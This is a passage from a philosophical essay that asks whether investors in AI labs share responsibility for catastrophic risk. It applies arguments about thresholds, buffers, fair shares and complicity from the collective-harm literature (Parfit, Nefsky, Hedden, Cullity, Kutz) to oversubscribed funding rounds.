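If the lab rents computing by the hour, there may be no meaningful threshold. A $10 million investment then buys a hundredth of a block for certain, and a hundredth of 8,000 is 80 again. As long as danger grows in proportion to computing, the expected value is the same whether the lab buys in blocks or by the hour. Chappell makes this point generally in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). Either many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot, and he thinks the expected harm is about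 the same in both cases.

Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses the term "chunky fallacy" for the objection that a company which plans in billions can't react to a few million. A system that reacts to large changes must react at some point to the small changes that make them up. This means the lab must react to some small sum at some point, but not that all the money becomes computing. If the lab spent a tenth of its new money on computing and the rest on things that added no danger, the 80 deaths would fall to eight.

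### Contributions too small to feel

All this assumes that at least one contribution makes things worse. Some philosophers think this is false of some harms, and they usually begin with two stories by Derek Parfit.

In the story of the Harmless Torturers, which the New Statesman (2025) retells partly in Parfit's words, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current on a thousand instruments, each attached to a victim. By the end, all the victims are in severe pain, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. In the other story, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop.

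Julia Nefsky holds that such cases have no threshold. Barnett (2018), in *No Free Lunch*, quotes her view that one drop is never enough to change how much a man suffers, however much water he already has. If she is right, the expected difference of one pint is zero, because a pint does not have even a small chance of making a large difference.

Parfit accepted that pain can get worse imperceptibly. Kagan finds that hard to believe, and argues that the stories are impossible as told. If we asked a victim at every level of current whether they were in pain, they would say no at level 0 and yes at level 1,000. If each level felt exactly like the one before, the victim would have to give the same answer at every level. So at some level the answer changes, perhaps only from a firm "no" to a hesitant one, and at that level the extra current changes what the victim feels.

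Barnett sets out two replies from Nefsky. The first is that a change in what victims say doesn't prove a change in what they feel. The second compares Kagan's argument to the sorites, the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Few people think this proves that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, and Nefsky thinks Kagan's argument depends on an equally quick solution for pain.

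In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden argues from how pains compare instead of from the victim's reports. "Exactly as painful as" is transitive, meaning that if A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. A chain of exactly equal steps therefore can't lead from no pain to agony, so some step must differ from the one before. Hedden thinks people confuse this relation with "I can't tell them apart", which is not transitive. Two objects can differ in temperature even if a thermometer gives the same reading for both. In reply to the charge about the heap, he argues that the heap puzzle depends on a vague yes-or-no word, whereas what matters morally about pain is largely how bad it is, which can change even when nobody can say exactly where "not in pain" ends.

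Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that equal suffering is transitive. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to 10,000. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down a step. Each of the others would lose one drop, which on Nefsky's view makes nobody's suffering worse, and she would gain almost a pint. Total suffering should therefore fall. But each step would still have one traveller and the same canteen, so if the travellers are all alike, total suffering can't fall.

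In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) strengthen the staircase argument and use it to derive the transitivity of equal suffering, which Hedden assumed. They note that somebody could escape the argument by saying that a group suffers more when everyone in it loses a drop, even if no member suffers more. They think a further argument blocks this escape. But they caution that the result proves only that there is a threshold somewhere between no water and a full pint, so Barnett goes too far when he concludes that the travellers will suffer more whenever one person keeps a pint back.

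*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) probably gives the version that is hardest to escape. In its example, a machine has power levels from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is horrible. One lottery gives the victim a level from 0 to 999, each equally likely. A second lottery turns every outcome up by one, so the levels run from 1 to 1,000. If turning the machine up by one never makes anyone worse off, it should be acceptable to give the victim the second lottery instead of the first. But both lotteries include every level from 1 to 999, with the same chances. The only difference is that the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain and the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible pain, so the second is plainly worse. The average effect came from the same cancellation, but Elga needs no scale for measuring harm and no theory of vague words. He doesn't claim to answer the separate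 worry that a chance of making a difference can be too small to matter.

Together, these arguments make it very hard to maintain that every contribution to a serious harm does nothing. That claim is also less useful to an investor than to a torturer. It is appealing in cases of pain because it seems odd to count a difference that nobody can feel. But a person either dies in a catastrophe or doesn't, and a small rise in the probability of death can matter even if nobody feels it. The smallness claim, which is about a lab's budget, is a better defense for the investor.

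Hedden admits one gap. Sometimes one outcome is neither better nor worse than another, nor equal to it. Someone choosing between a job in philosophy and a job in journalism may find neither better, and still find neither better if the philosophy job paid $100 more. If the jobs had been equal, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better. A little more computing might likewise bring a new medicine to some people and a new danger to others, and nobody could measure the two on one scale. Each step could then be not worse than the one before, even though the last outcome is far worse than the first.

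Hedden answers with a rule for such choices, which is to reject an act if some alternative does better on every scoring of the outcomes that respects the comparisons we can make. When all the steps are equally likely, the outcomes in the middle cancel on each scoring, leaving only the first and last to compare, and the rule rejects the act after all. But this result needs the same even spread of probabilities as before, and Hedden acknowledges that a rival rule would permit the act.

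### Too weak or too strong

In the other objection, Nefsky grants that every contribution has some chance of doing harm. The example in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* is driving. Ms. Lavish has a heated indoor pool, travels constantly and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles or takes the bus, and once in a while drives to the woods for a hike. Nefsky thinks that on any good theory Lavish is open to criticism and Green is not, and that expected value can't support both verdicts.

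The expected-difference reply may be too weak to show that Lavish is at fault. If her drive pushes the world's emissions over some threshold, other drivers would have pushed them over it a tiny fraction of a second later. John Broome replies that even such a delay can change the weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nefsky answers that a random change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. She allows that Lavish might still make a lasting difference if global emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, but the chance is so small that the pleasure of the drive could outweigh the expected harm.

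Labs have the same problem with timing. At OpenAI's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, $10 million is a little over two hours' income. A lab that was $10 million short of the price of a cluster might order it later the same day. The worked example avoids this by treating a missing block as lost for good. That would be right if funding stopped soon afterwards, because of a new law or a market crash, and the lab never made up the shortfall. Otherwise the investor's refusal causes a short delay. The value of refusing then depends on how much danger the delay removes, which is likely to be far less than the danger of the whole block.

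In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell answers an earlier statement of Nefsky's doubts. Nefsky had imagined a single victim and a thousand torturers, each of whom gets a pleasant back massage for adding a fraction of a barely noticeable pain. Expected value seems to permit this. Chappell replies that a tiny increase in pain could be serious if it lasted for decades. If it were so brief that the massages outweighed it, the torturers as a group would gain more than the victim lost. The case would then be about whether many small pleasures can justify one person's agony, not about acts that make no difference. As for tiny chances, he doubts that people can be confident they are far from a threshold when others may also be changing their habits for moral reasons.

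Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities altogether. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, mentions this as one possible way to resist Broome's argument, since ordinary expected value leads to paradoxes in some extreme cases. An investor with a 1 in 100 million chance of contributing to a catastrophe might use this rule to ignore the risk. But if all 1,000 investors in the example did the same, they would count the round as harmless when it carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everybody. Chappell calls this mistake "rounding to zero".

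The other half of Nefsky's dilemma is that expected value may be too strong, condemning acts that aren't wrong. She stipulates that one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips to the woods produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, so they have the same expected value. If Lavish's drive is wrong, then Green's trip is wrong too. It doesn't help to say that Green does far fewer wrong things, because Nefsky thinks Green does nothing wrong by going for a hike. It also doesn't help to say that a rare treat is more enjoyable, since Lavish may love her weekly drive just as much. Nefsky suggests that people have a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time, which Green fulfils and Lavish doesn't.

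Bakshi extends the complaint by arguing that Broome's reasoning would require people to skip a breath whenever they comfortably could, because breath contains carbon dioxide. This is less convincing, since the carbon we breathe out came from plants that had recently taken it from the air, so a breath adds almost no carbon overall. Bakshi says that Broome can't use this answer because he looks only at expected harm, but the expected harm of a breath surely depends on how much carbon it adds.

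Nefsky concedes that her dilemma won't move someone who already accepts expected value as a general guide to action. Her view and Kagan's also leave room for a compromise, in which a small expected harm counts as a reason against an act without making the act wrong. Nefsky allows that Green may have some reason to stay at home, and denies only that Green does wrong by going. Kagan says that consequentialism "condemns" acts with bad expected results, and deliberately avoids saying that it forbids them. We would then need some other way to decide when the reason becomes a duty.

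For investors, both halves of the dilemma depend on how dangerous each block is, which nobody knows. Suppose it is worth $10 million to prevent one death. In the worked example, ten shares at $830 carry 0.0066 expected deaths, or about $66,000 of harm, which is far more than any likely profit. If each block were a thousand times less dangerous, the harm would be about $66, less than the roughly $140 the buyer's shares had gained by the afternoon after the offering. If each block were a million times less dangerous, the harm would be about seven cents. The method gives a definite answer in each case, but investors can't use it to determine which case is real.

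The objection that this reasoning demands too much is weaker for investing than for driving. Nobody can live without causing some emissions, which is partly why it seems harsh to criticise Green, but almost anyone with $830 to invest can buy shares in a different company. Customers fund labs too, though. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription comes to $240 a year, and if the lab spent that money as it spends an investor's, a year's subscription would cause more than a quarter of the expected harm of the ten shares. The true figure is lower because part of the fee covers the cost of answering that customer's questions, but a consequentialist who objects to the shares has to count the rest of the fee.

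## The fair-share reply

Under the fair-share reply, an investor is responsible for part of a danger that the whole group of investors funded, even if that investor is certain that others would replace the money. The expected-difference reply implies that an investor with this certainty does nothing wrong by investing.

Philosophers who defend this idea disagree about what makes someone part of the group. Some think supplying part of the money may be enough. Others ask whether the investor was unfair to the people who refused, or whether the investor adopted the group's aim.

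### An equal part of the total

The simplest version of the fair-share reply divides the harm equally among the people who caused it. In the invented round of a thousand tickets, the investors together added 80,000 expected deaths, so each would be responsible for 80. That was also the expected difference for an investor who didn't know how close the lab was to its next block of computing. But if the investor learns that another bidder would certainly have bought the ticket, the expected difference falls to zero, while the equal share stays at 80.

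Derek Parfit thought counting shares this way was a mistake, and he used an imagined rescue to show why. A hundred miners are trapped in a shaft, and floodwater is rising. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Three people are already going there. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place on the platform.

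Suppose all five of you go to the platform and save the hundred miners. On the equal-share view, your share is twenty lives. That is more than the ten you could save elsewhere, so on this view you should join the other four. But they would have saved the miners without you, so the ten people elsewhere die needlessly.

Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes from the other people's shares. Without you, the four would have had 25 lives each, and with you they have 20. Your joining reduces their combined share by 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves you with 20 − 20 = 0, so you should save the ten instead.

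He then removes the fifth person, so the miners will die if you leave, and lets you save fifty people elsewhere instead of ten. Your share of the hundred is 25, which is less than fifty, so on the repaired view you should leave, and fifty more people die than if you had stayed. A second repair also counts what your presence adds to the others' shares, which is 25 lives for each of three people, so your total becomes 25 + 75 = 100. This correctly implies that you should stay, but each of the four now gets credit for all hundred lives, so the credit is no longer divided into shares. Parfit concludes that we should compare what would happen if we did one thing with what would happen if we did another.

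The first rescue is the hardest case for the fair-share reply because the fifth rescuer does what a replacement investor does. Suppose a fund can buy one of the thousand tickets and give the profit to a hospital, which will use it to save ten lives. If the fund declines, another bidder will certainly buy the ticket. If responsibility is divided into equal shares, the fund would be responsible for 80 deaths by investing and would save only ten lives, so it should decline. But if it declines, the lab still gets the same $10 billion, the world faces the same danger, and the ten patients die.

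A defender of equal shares can make a narrower claim, that shares determine who is responsible for an outcome, not what anyone should do beforehand. If all five people had stood on the platform, the miners would have had reason to thank all five. Parfit's example doesn't count against this claim, because it is about how to save the most lives. But the narrower claim doesn't help an investor decide whether to invest.

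### Acts that do harm together

Parfit argued that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made any difference. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit found absurd.

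This seems to apply to everyone who invests in an oversubscribed round, but it is hard to say who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, though Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

This rule clears some people who look guilty. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Knowing this, Y saves a stranger's life in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y would not have done this if X hadn't poisoned the man. The smallest group is therefore X alone, and Y acts rightly. An investor who buys shares only because the lab will get the money anyway, and who hopes to do some good as an owner, could claim to be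 in Y's position. Tallinn's plan to displace careless investors' money had this form. Someone who would have bought the shares regardless of what others did can't make this claim.

Crowded rounds cause a further problem, because there is no single smallest group of investors whose refusal would leave the round short. Suppose a thousand funds each bid $60 million for a $10 billion round. If 833 of them withdraw, the other 167 have still bid $10.02 billion, so the lab raises the full amount. The round falls short if any 834 of the funds withdraw.

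Parfit knew of such cases and proposed, for good deeds, that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that they believe is already too large, or would be if they joined. For example, if a water cart for thirsty men is full, adding another pint only makes it overflow. But if the same rule covers harm, an investor who believes that a lab has more backers than it needs has no moral reason to stay out, as the replaceability claim implies. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted that his detailed principles left out the acts he had wanted them to cover.

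Nefsky also asks why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count as one of its causes. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, answers with a theory of causation on which an act helps to cause a result if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events that was enough to produce that result. In one case, ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, and all the rocks hit him at once. Ten would have been enough to kill him, so no single rock was necessary, but Katz thinks that every thrower helped to cause the death. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and A, B, C and D all vote for it, the motion would have passed without A's vote, but A still helped to pass it because the votes of A, B and C were enough together and would not have been enough without A's.

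By this test, a fund that paid $10 million helped to cause the lab to have its $10 billion, but a fund whose bid the lab rejected did not, because its money never arrived. The test separates the investor from the replacement, which Parfit's smallest group could not do. It also avoids an odd result that Katz describes. If only difference-making counted, a shopper who objected to slave-made dresses could stay innocent by buying them from a giant chain instead of a small trader. An investor could likewise stay innocent by choosing the lab with the most bidders.

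However, helping to cause something is a weak charge. Katz concedes that one purchase from a huge company contributes very little, and doubts that such purchases are usually wrong, all things considered. This is a much better defense for someone who buys ten shares than for an investor as large as SoftBank.

### Pulling one's weight

A different approach criticises people for being unfair, whatever they cause. In *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, Cullity (2015) imagines eight people on a beach who could save a drowning man by rowing a lifeboat together. Seven row out and save him, hardly noticing the extra work, while the eighth stays on the sand. Cullity thinks the eighth still acts wrongly, because either he doesn't care whether the man drowns, or he accepts that somebody must go and leaves it to the others. In an earlier paper that Nefsky quotes, Cullity called the duty to join in "pulling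 one's weight in what we all ought to be doing".

If investors together have a duty not to fund a dangerous lab, each of them has that duty once others have begun to refuse. Those who refuse give up profit to keep money from the lab, and an investor who funds it anyway leaves that sacrifice to them.

Glover used his contrast between pushing a car and voting to answer this kind of argument. If two of eight people stop pushing, the other six can fairly complain of the extra work, but nobody has to vote harder because someone else stays at home on election day. Glover called objecting to the non-voter anyway a "dog-in-the-manger version of justice", after the fable of a dog that keeps cattle from hay it can't eat itself.

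Nefsky replies that this misreads Cullity's complaint. Cullity objects that one person relied on others to meet a duty that the whole group had, and made an exception for himself, not that this person gained while the rest stayed as they were. Pomona College's lecture notes similarly defend fairness by arguing that someone who cares about it can think unfairness bad even when it burdens nobody. Nefsky's separate objection, the superfluity problem, is that an act that does nothing towards a goal can't be anybody's share of reaching it.

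The appeal to fairness has a stronger basis in a funding round than in an election. If all of the thousand funds that each bid $60 million take part, each gets $10 million of shares. If half refuse, the other five hundred still offer $30 billion, so the lab fills its round and each remaining fund gets $20 million of shares. If the shares do well, those funds earn twice as much because the others stayed out. Glover could repeat his objection, since no single fund's participation makes any refuser worse off. But the funds that took part have profited from other funds' restraint, which looks much more like taking advantage than staying at home on election day does.

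Unfortunately for the argument, those five hundred refusals also kept no money from the lab.

### Are enough investors refusing?

Cullity's fair-share duty applies only when other people are already doing their part. If nobody else is launching the lifeboat, he says, I don't have to get in alone and row in a circle. Nefsky objects that this gives no one a reason to go first. The situation of investors in AI labs is close to the lifeboat case, since most of them have been competing for shares. A few people have declined to invest for moral reasons, as Wei Dai did in 2021, and the question is whether they are enough for the duty to apply to other investors.

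There may be enough of them. Cullity (2019) argues in *Climate harms* that even a handful of people can give others a reason to join them, even without a plan or an agreement. Strangers who donate to an online appeal for a sick child's operation are acting together in the sense his argument requires. The group also doesn't have to be doing the best thing possible. A mission that sets out to save ten people when it could have saved twenty still deserves help.

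But the group's action must be worthwhile. Cullity tests this by comparing the good the group can expect to do with the burden on its members, and by asking how far they would be responsible for the harm if they did nothing. His example is people who pay to offset their carbon emissions. He estimates that 400,000 of them would prevent at least 100,000 deaths, at a cost of about $8 billion over their lifetimes. A small group can do this because every tonne of carbon it removes reduces the total, whatever everybody else emits.

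Refusals in a crowded round don't add up in that way. If ten of the thousand funds withdraw, bids of $59.4 billion remain. The ten have given up their profit, and an eleventh could do the same, but 824 funds besides these ten would have to withdraw before the lab lost any money. Their action isn't worthwhile as an attempt to reduce the lab's funding, so Cullity's argument gives nobody a reason to take part.

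If a dozen worried investors had together refused to join Anthropic's first round, which had fewer investors than later ones, the company might have started later or with less money, though Tallinn denies this. By the public offering of November 2026, a dozen ordinary investors could hardly have reduced the amount raised by refusing. The fairness argument was therefore strongest when almost nobody was refusing, which is when Cullity's condition was hardest to meet.

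Refusing to invest might also influence people. Cullity finds it fanciful that someone who uses less energy sends governments a political signal, because governments don't read energy use as an opinion about climate policy. Similarly, if a fund quietly doesn't bid, others will assume that it disliked the price. An investor who publishes reasons for refusing is closer to campaigning. Cullity adds that a campaign may fairly ask its members to live as it wants others to live. Someone who joined a movement against frontier labs could then owe it to the other members not to hold the labs' shares.

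Some investors would say that only governments can make AI safe, so the right response is to support regulation and keep investing. Cullity examines the same defence in the case of Londoners who burned coal at home before the Clean Air Act of 1956. Researchers now think that the smog of 1952 caused 12,000 extra deaths. A householder might have said that his job was to support a new law, and that he could burn coal like everyone else until it passed. Cullity agrees that the householder should have supported the law, but thinks he still had reasons to do less harm in the meantime. The investor's defence is a little better than the householder's, because other investors may supply the money that one investor withholds, whereas nobody else would have burned the coal that a householder saved.

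Where a joint refusal could work, Cullity would ask much more of each investor than an equal share. Suppose twenty people can save someone from a burning building by acting together. None of them can conclude that they owe only a twentieth of the effort they would owe alone, because the trapped person can ask every one of them, "How much are you willing to do to help me?" Likewise, investors who could together stop the round of a thousand tickets couldn't limit their sacrifice to what 80 expected deaths would justify. Each would have to consider what it is reasonable to give up, alongside the others, to prevent all 80,000. But Cullity holds that the total sacrifice must be worth making, so a billion people shouldn't give up their lives to save a million.

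### The lookout

Cullity's second argument doesn't depend on anyone else refusing. In the example, a gang drags a man into a building to assault him and asks you to guard the door. You agree, but the police never come, so you never shout a warning, and somebody else would have guarded the door if you had said no. The victim can still ask why you joined in, and Cullity thinks "I made no difference" doesn't answer him.

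The lookout resembles the replaceable investor more closely than anyone in the earlier examples does. He is part of the gang because he fits his actions to theirs. He is ready to shout in time for them to escape, and to watch a different door if they tell him to. A stranger whose phone the gang had secretly wired to a bomb would be part of the attack only in the way that the wire is. The lookout doesn't have to want the man hurt. Cullity allows that he may care only about being paid, so investors can't escape the comparison by saying that their aim was to make money.

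Unlike a gang that means to hurt its victim, though, a lab doesn't mean to cause a catastrophe, so another of Cullity's examples is a better match. A group of partners run a business that discharges toxic waste into the water supply, and people are poisoned. None of the partners wants this, but Cullity thinks each of them acts wrongly because they have organised their own work around a reckless business.

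He doesn't think the same is true of people who add to climate change by using energy. They don't belong to any worldwide organisation that could be reckless, and they aren't cheering the damage on like someone who runs to join a riot. An AI lab is a company with managers and plans, so it is an organisation that can be reckless, and there is a definite way of joining it.

Investors still differ from the partners, who run their business. Anthropic's outside shareholders have almost no say in what the company does, and most do nothing for it after paying. A lead investor who inspects the accounts and negotiates the terms is closer to a partner.

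The argument also assumes that the lab is doing something wrong. An assault is clearly wrong, but Moskovitz said that he and his wife backed Anthropic to promote safety. If they were right about the company, they were more like the lifeboat crew than the gang, and fairness might even have given other people a reason to invest. Thinking about participation can't settle whether they were right, because both of Cullity's arguments start from a judgement of what the group does and apply it to the members.

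### Sharing an aim

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gives a more exact account of what it takes to be a member. He distinguishes harms that people cause by acting jointly from harms, such as environmental damage, that many people cause without acting together. As Katz explains it, people act jointly when they have roughly the same goal and each does something meant to contribute to it. Suppose two children are building a sandcastle and one fills a bucket with water. Filling the bucket is part of building the castle if the water is for wetting the sand, but not if it is for pouring over the other child's head.

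Kutz holds that everyone who takes part in a group's action shares authorship of it, and is accountable for the results even if nobody intended them. In his example, two friends go on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks from the car, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend at the car has done nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks this friend still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost, because the two were picnicking together. This friend owes more than someone would for a pure accident, but less than the one who spread the blanket.

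Kutz also discusses the air crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. Any one airman could say that the city would have burned just as badly without him. Kutz holds him accountable anyway, because he knew the shared goal and did his part towards it. On Katz's reading, this applies even to an airman who opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

A private funding round fits this account well. The investors typically sign the same purchase agreement, they all know that its purpose is to fund the lab, and each pays as part of that plan. Drivers share no such plan. Customers don't fit either, according to Kutz, because a woman who buys a dress wants the dress, whereas the shop's staff work together to sell dresses at a profit. An investor does want the company to profit and pays to help it do so. By Kutz's test, that puts investors nearer to the lab's employees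 than to its customers.

The fair-share reply fits less well as investors get further from the lab. Someone who orders ten shares in a public offering signs nothing with the other buyers and may never think about them. A member of a special purpose vehicle has joined a plan to own the shares, perhaps without knowing much about the company. Someone who buys on the stock exchange the day after the offering hopes for the same profit but gives the lab no money, so it is hard to say what part they have played in funding it. The size of the stake doesn't matter here. A person who put $100,000 into a private round could count as a participant, while a pension fund that later bought a billion dollars of shares on the exchange might not.

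Few investors intend the risk. They intend the lab to have the money, and the danger comes from what the lab builds. Kutz can reply that nobody intended to ruin the flowers either. But the picnic example supports only a mild conclusion. Nefsky points out that the friend at the car did nothing they ought not to have done, so someone can owe an apology for a joint act without having been wrong to take part in it.

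Nefsky answers on Kutz's behalf that the friend had no reason to expect any damage, whereas Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together. Investors in AI labs fall somewhere in between. A catastrophe may be unlikely, but it could hardly surprise them, because the heads of three leading labs have signed a warning about extinction. Tallinn's case is very different from the picnic, since he has given such warnings himself for years, but the case of someone who bought ten shares because a friend recommended them may be quite similar to it. Nefsky doubts that the answer works even for the torturers, and asks why being a joint author of a harm should make it wrong to take part when taking part adds nothing to the harm.

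Kutz therefore better explains why investors might owe something after investing than why they should refuse to invest. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, builds on his work and separates these two questions. Hormio holds that complicit people have something to answer for, but may deserve full blame, partial blame or none, and that sometimes only regret is appropriate. One of Kutz's everyday examples, which Hormio mentions, is owning stock in a company that does business in a country whose government doesn't tolerate political opposition. People's feelings about such connections range from discomfort to guilt.

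Kutz wanted the connection to have legal force. A later chapter of *Complicity* argues against limiting shareholders' liability for the wrongs of the companies they invest in. Under current law, shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought ten shares in Anthropic's public offering therefore has $830 at risk, however much damage the company does.

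## Can investors know that a round is far from any threshold?

The figure of 80 expected deaths per $10 million ticket in the expected-difference reply depends on the investor not knowing how close the lab is to its next block of computing. An investor bidding in a round that has attracted three times the money it needs seems to know more than that. If the round will almost certainly fill, the chance of being pivotal may be far smaller than 1 in 100. The catastrophe would be no larger, so the expected deaths per ticket would fall with that chance.

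The positions differ first on how much investors know. To isolate this question, suppose that when one investor withdraws, nobody else changes their bid or makes a new one in response. Existing surplus bids can still fill the gap.

### The T-shirt maker

Budolfson describes a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, but the shirts cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. Richard will keep printing 20,000 unless he sells more than 18,000 in a month, in which case he will print 25,000 the next month.

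Kagan's reasoning about chickens implies that a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 more shirts, so each purchase adds one shirt on average. A customer who knows Richard's sales figures can see that this is wrong, because a purchase matters only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt that month. Suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is 0.00000006 extra shirts.

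Budolfson thinks real supply chains work much like Richard's business. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, for example, so a shop can sell one chicken fewer without ordering one fewer. He calls this slack a buffer, and he cares more about how reliable buffers are than how large they are. If a buyer can count on some slack at every stage between the shop and the farm, the chance that one purchase affects the farm soon becomes almost zero. He compares the buyer to a voter who knows from reliable information that one candidate has a clear lead.

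He also denies that an effect must be large in proportion to how unlikely it is. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford to feed and then take whatever price they get.

### What a buffer does to a threshold

Hedden answers that buffers move thresholds without removing them. If a wholesaler can get rid of a few unsold birds cheaply, sales may have to fall further before it orders less. One customer is then less likely to cause a cut, but the cut will be larger if it comes. Kagan's argument already allowed for thresholds that are very far apart.

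Some slack doesn't move the thresholds. In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) imagine two grocery stores. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell and gets rid of the surplus. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but if both stores expect to sell ten more chickens, both raise their orders by ten.

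A customer who sees a shop throwing chicken away therefore learns very little about the next order. McMullen and Halteman add in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that the waste could even be a sign that the shop has been ordering too much and is close to cutting back.

Isaacs and his co-authors also consider the idea that information about one purchase gets lost on its way to the farm. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon, wholesalers passed them on by skywriting, and each method worked only one time in ten, a single purchase would have a hundredth of its full effect. But so would each of a million purchases, and economists can estimate their combined effect. On one estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. With orders lost this way, they would raise about 7,600 more.

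Hedden replies to the point about ranchers that Budolfson looks only at the short term. A lower price this year leaves ranchers with less money for cattle next year. It may also lead some of them to switch to sheep, or keep newcomers out of the business. Hedden thinks one person's purchases are most likely to have a large effect by changing these investment decisions.

McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, explain why such effects are common in competitive markets. Most farmers absorb a small fall in price. Those who respond are barely breaking even, and competition ensures that some farmers always are. In the American chicken industry, the smallest practical change might be to delay one farm's delivery of birds by a day, or about 900 chickens. On that assumption, they estimate that a customer has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

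They also argue that a purchase can matter later even if it triggers nothing now. If a customer leaves a chicken on the shelf, the shop has one more in stock when it next orders. Votes don't accumulate like this, because nobody can count them again at the next election.

An oversubscribed round is more like an election. If one investor withdraws and the round still fills, the lab raises the same amount of money, so the withdrawal doesn't affect its next order of chips. The excess demand could still affect the lab's plans, since a company that has just turned away $20 billion may ask for more next time.

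### What a buyer would have to know

Hedden's remaining reply concerns the evidence a buyer would need. Richard's customer knows where the threshold is and how many shirts other people usually buy. It isn't enough to know that there are buffers somewhere and that past sales follow some trend. Hedden says he has no idea even roughly how many chickens the world eats, and he doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds if long-run effects also count.

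He accepts that better information usually lowers the expected effect. Most purchases trigger nothing, so most buyers who learned all the facts would find that theirs triggers nothing, though the rare buyer right at a threshold would find that theirs does trigger a change.

A buyer can know quite a lot, however, and still do serious expected harm. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens once he has sold 23. The number that other customers buy each day follows the total of two twelve-sided dice, so it is usually near the middle of the range and seldom as high as 22. Michaelson concludes that buying a chicken there does far less expected harm than killing one. But three of the 144 ways the dice can land add up to 22, so the customer has a 1 in 48 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, which is about half a chicken in expectation.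 The expected harm is near zero for Richard's customer only because sales have never come near 18,000.

Isaacs and colleagues work out how precise the knowledge would have to be. They suppose that a well-informed American in 2022 expects the country to eat 9.6 billion chickens that year and is 95% sure of being right to within 20 million. That sounds precise, but production responds to changes of a million birds or fewer, so the consumer still doesn't know which of many thresholds might be close. They prove that the effect of one purchase can't fall far below the average effect unless the buyer's probabilities bunch together within a narrow range. In this case about 4% of the probability lies in the likeliest range of a million birds. They double that figure to allow for the possibility that production responds more strongly than the average suggests, and subtract the result from the average:

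0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68.

One purchase therefore adds at least 0.68 of a chicken.

They accept that this conclusion might not hold for a buyer with more precise knowledge. In an example they take from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, a restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, which it has done every month for ten years. One customer is very unlikely to change the order. They still calculate that buying twenty sandwiches, which use one chicken, adds more than 0.08 of a chicken on average. They suggest that the example would be more convincing if the order hadn't changed for a hundred years, since ten years of steady sales can't rule out an unusual month.

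In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham conclude that reasoning about thresholds can't give a general verdict for or against buying meat. In their model of a burger chain, one steer makes 4,560 burgers if nothing goes to waste, so a customer who gives up one burger has a 1 in 4,560 chance of sparing a steer. This chance doesn't depend on the number of other customers, but only because they assume that the customer has no idea how many there are. Investors usually have some idea of how many others are bidding.

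An oversubscribed round looks more like the sandwich chain than the national chicken market. Isaacs and colleagues' argument relies on evidence that a million extra purchases make a large difference. But if a round has $30 billion of bids for $10 billion of shares, a thousand investors with $10 million each could all withdraw and it would still fill. The average effect of those withdrawals is zero, so the argument gives no reason to expect a single withdrawal to have any effect.

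### What the lead investor sees

Hedden allows for exceptions that fit funding rounds well. Voters know from polls roughly how close an election is, so a voter in a one-sided race can be confident that one vote won't decide it. Hedden adds that voters who aren't sure which candidate is better should lower their estimate of the expected effect further, and an investor who isn't sure whether a lab adds to the danger or reduces it should do the same.

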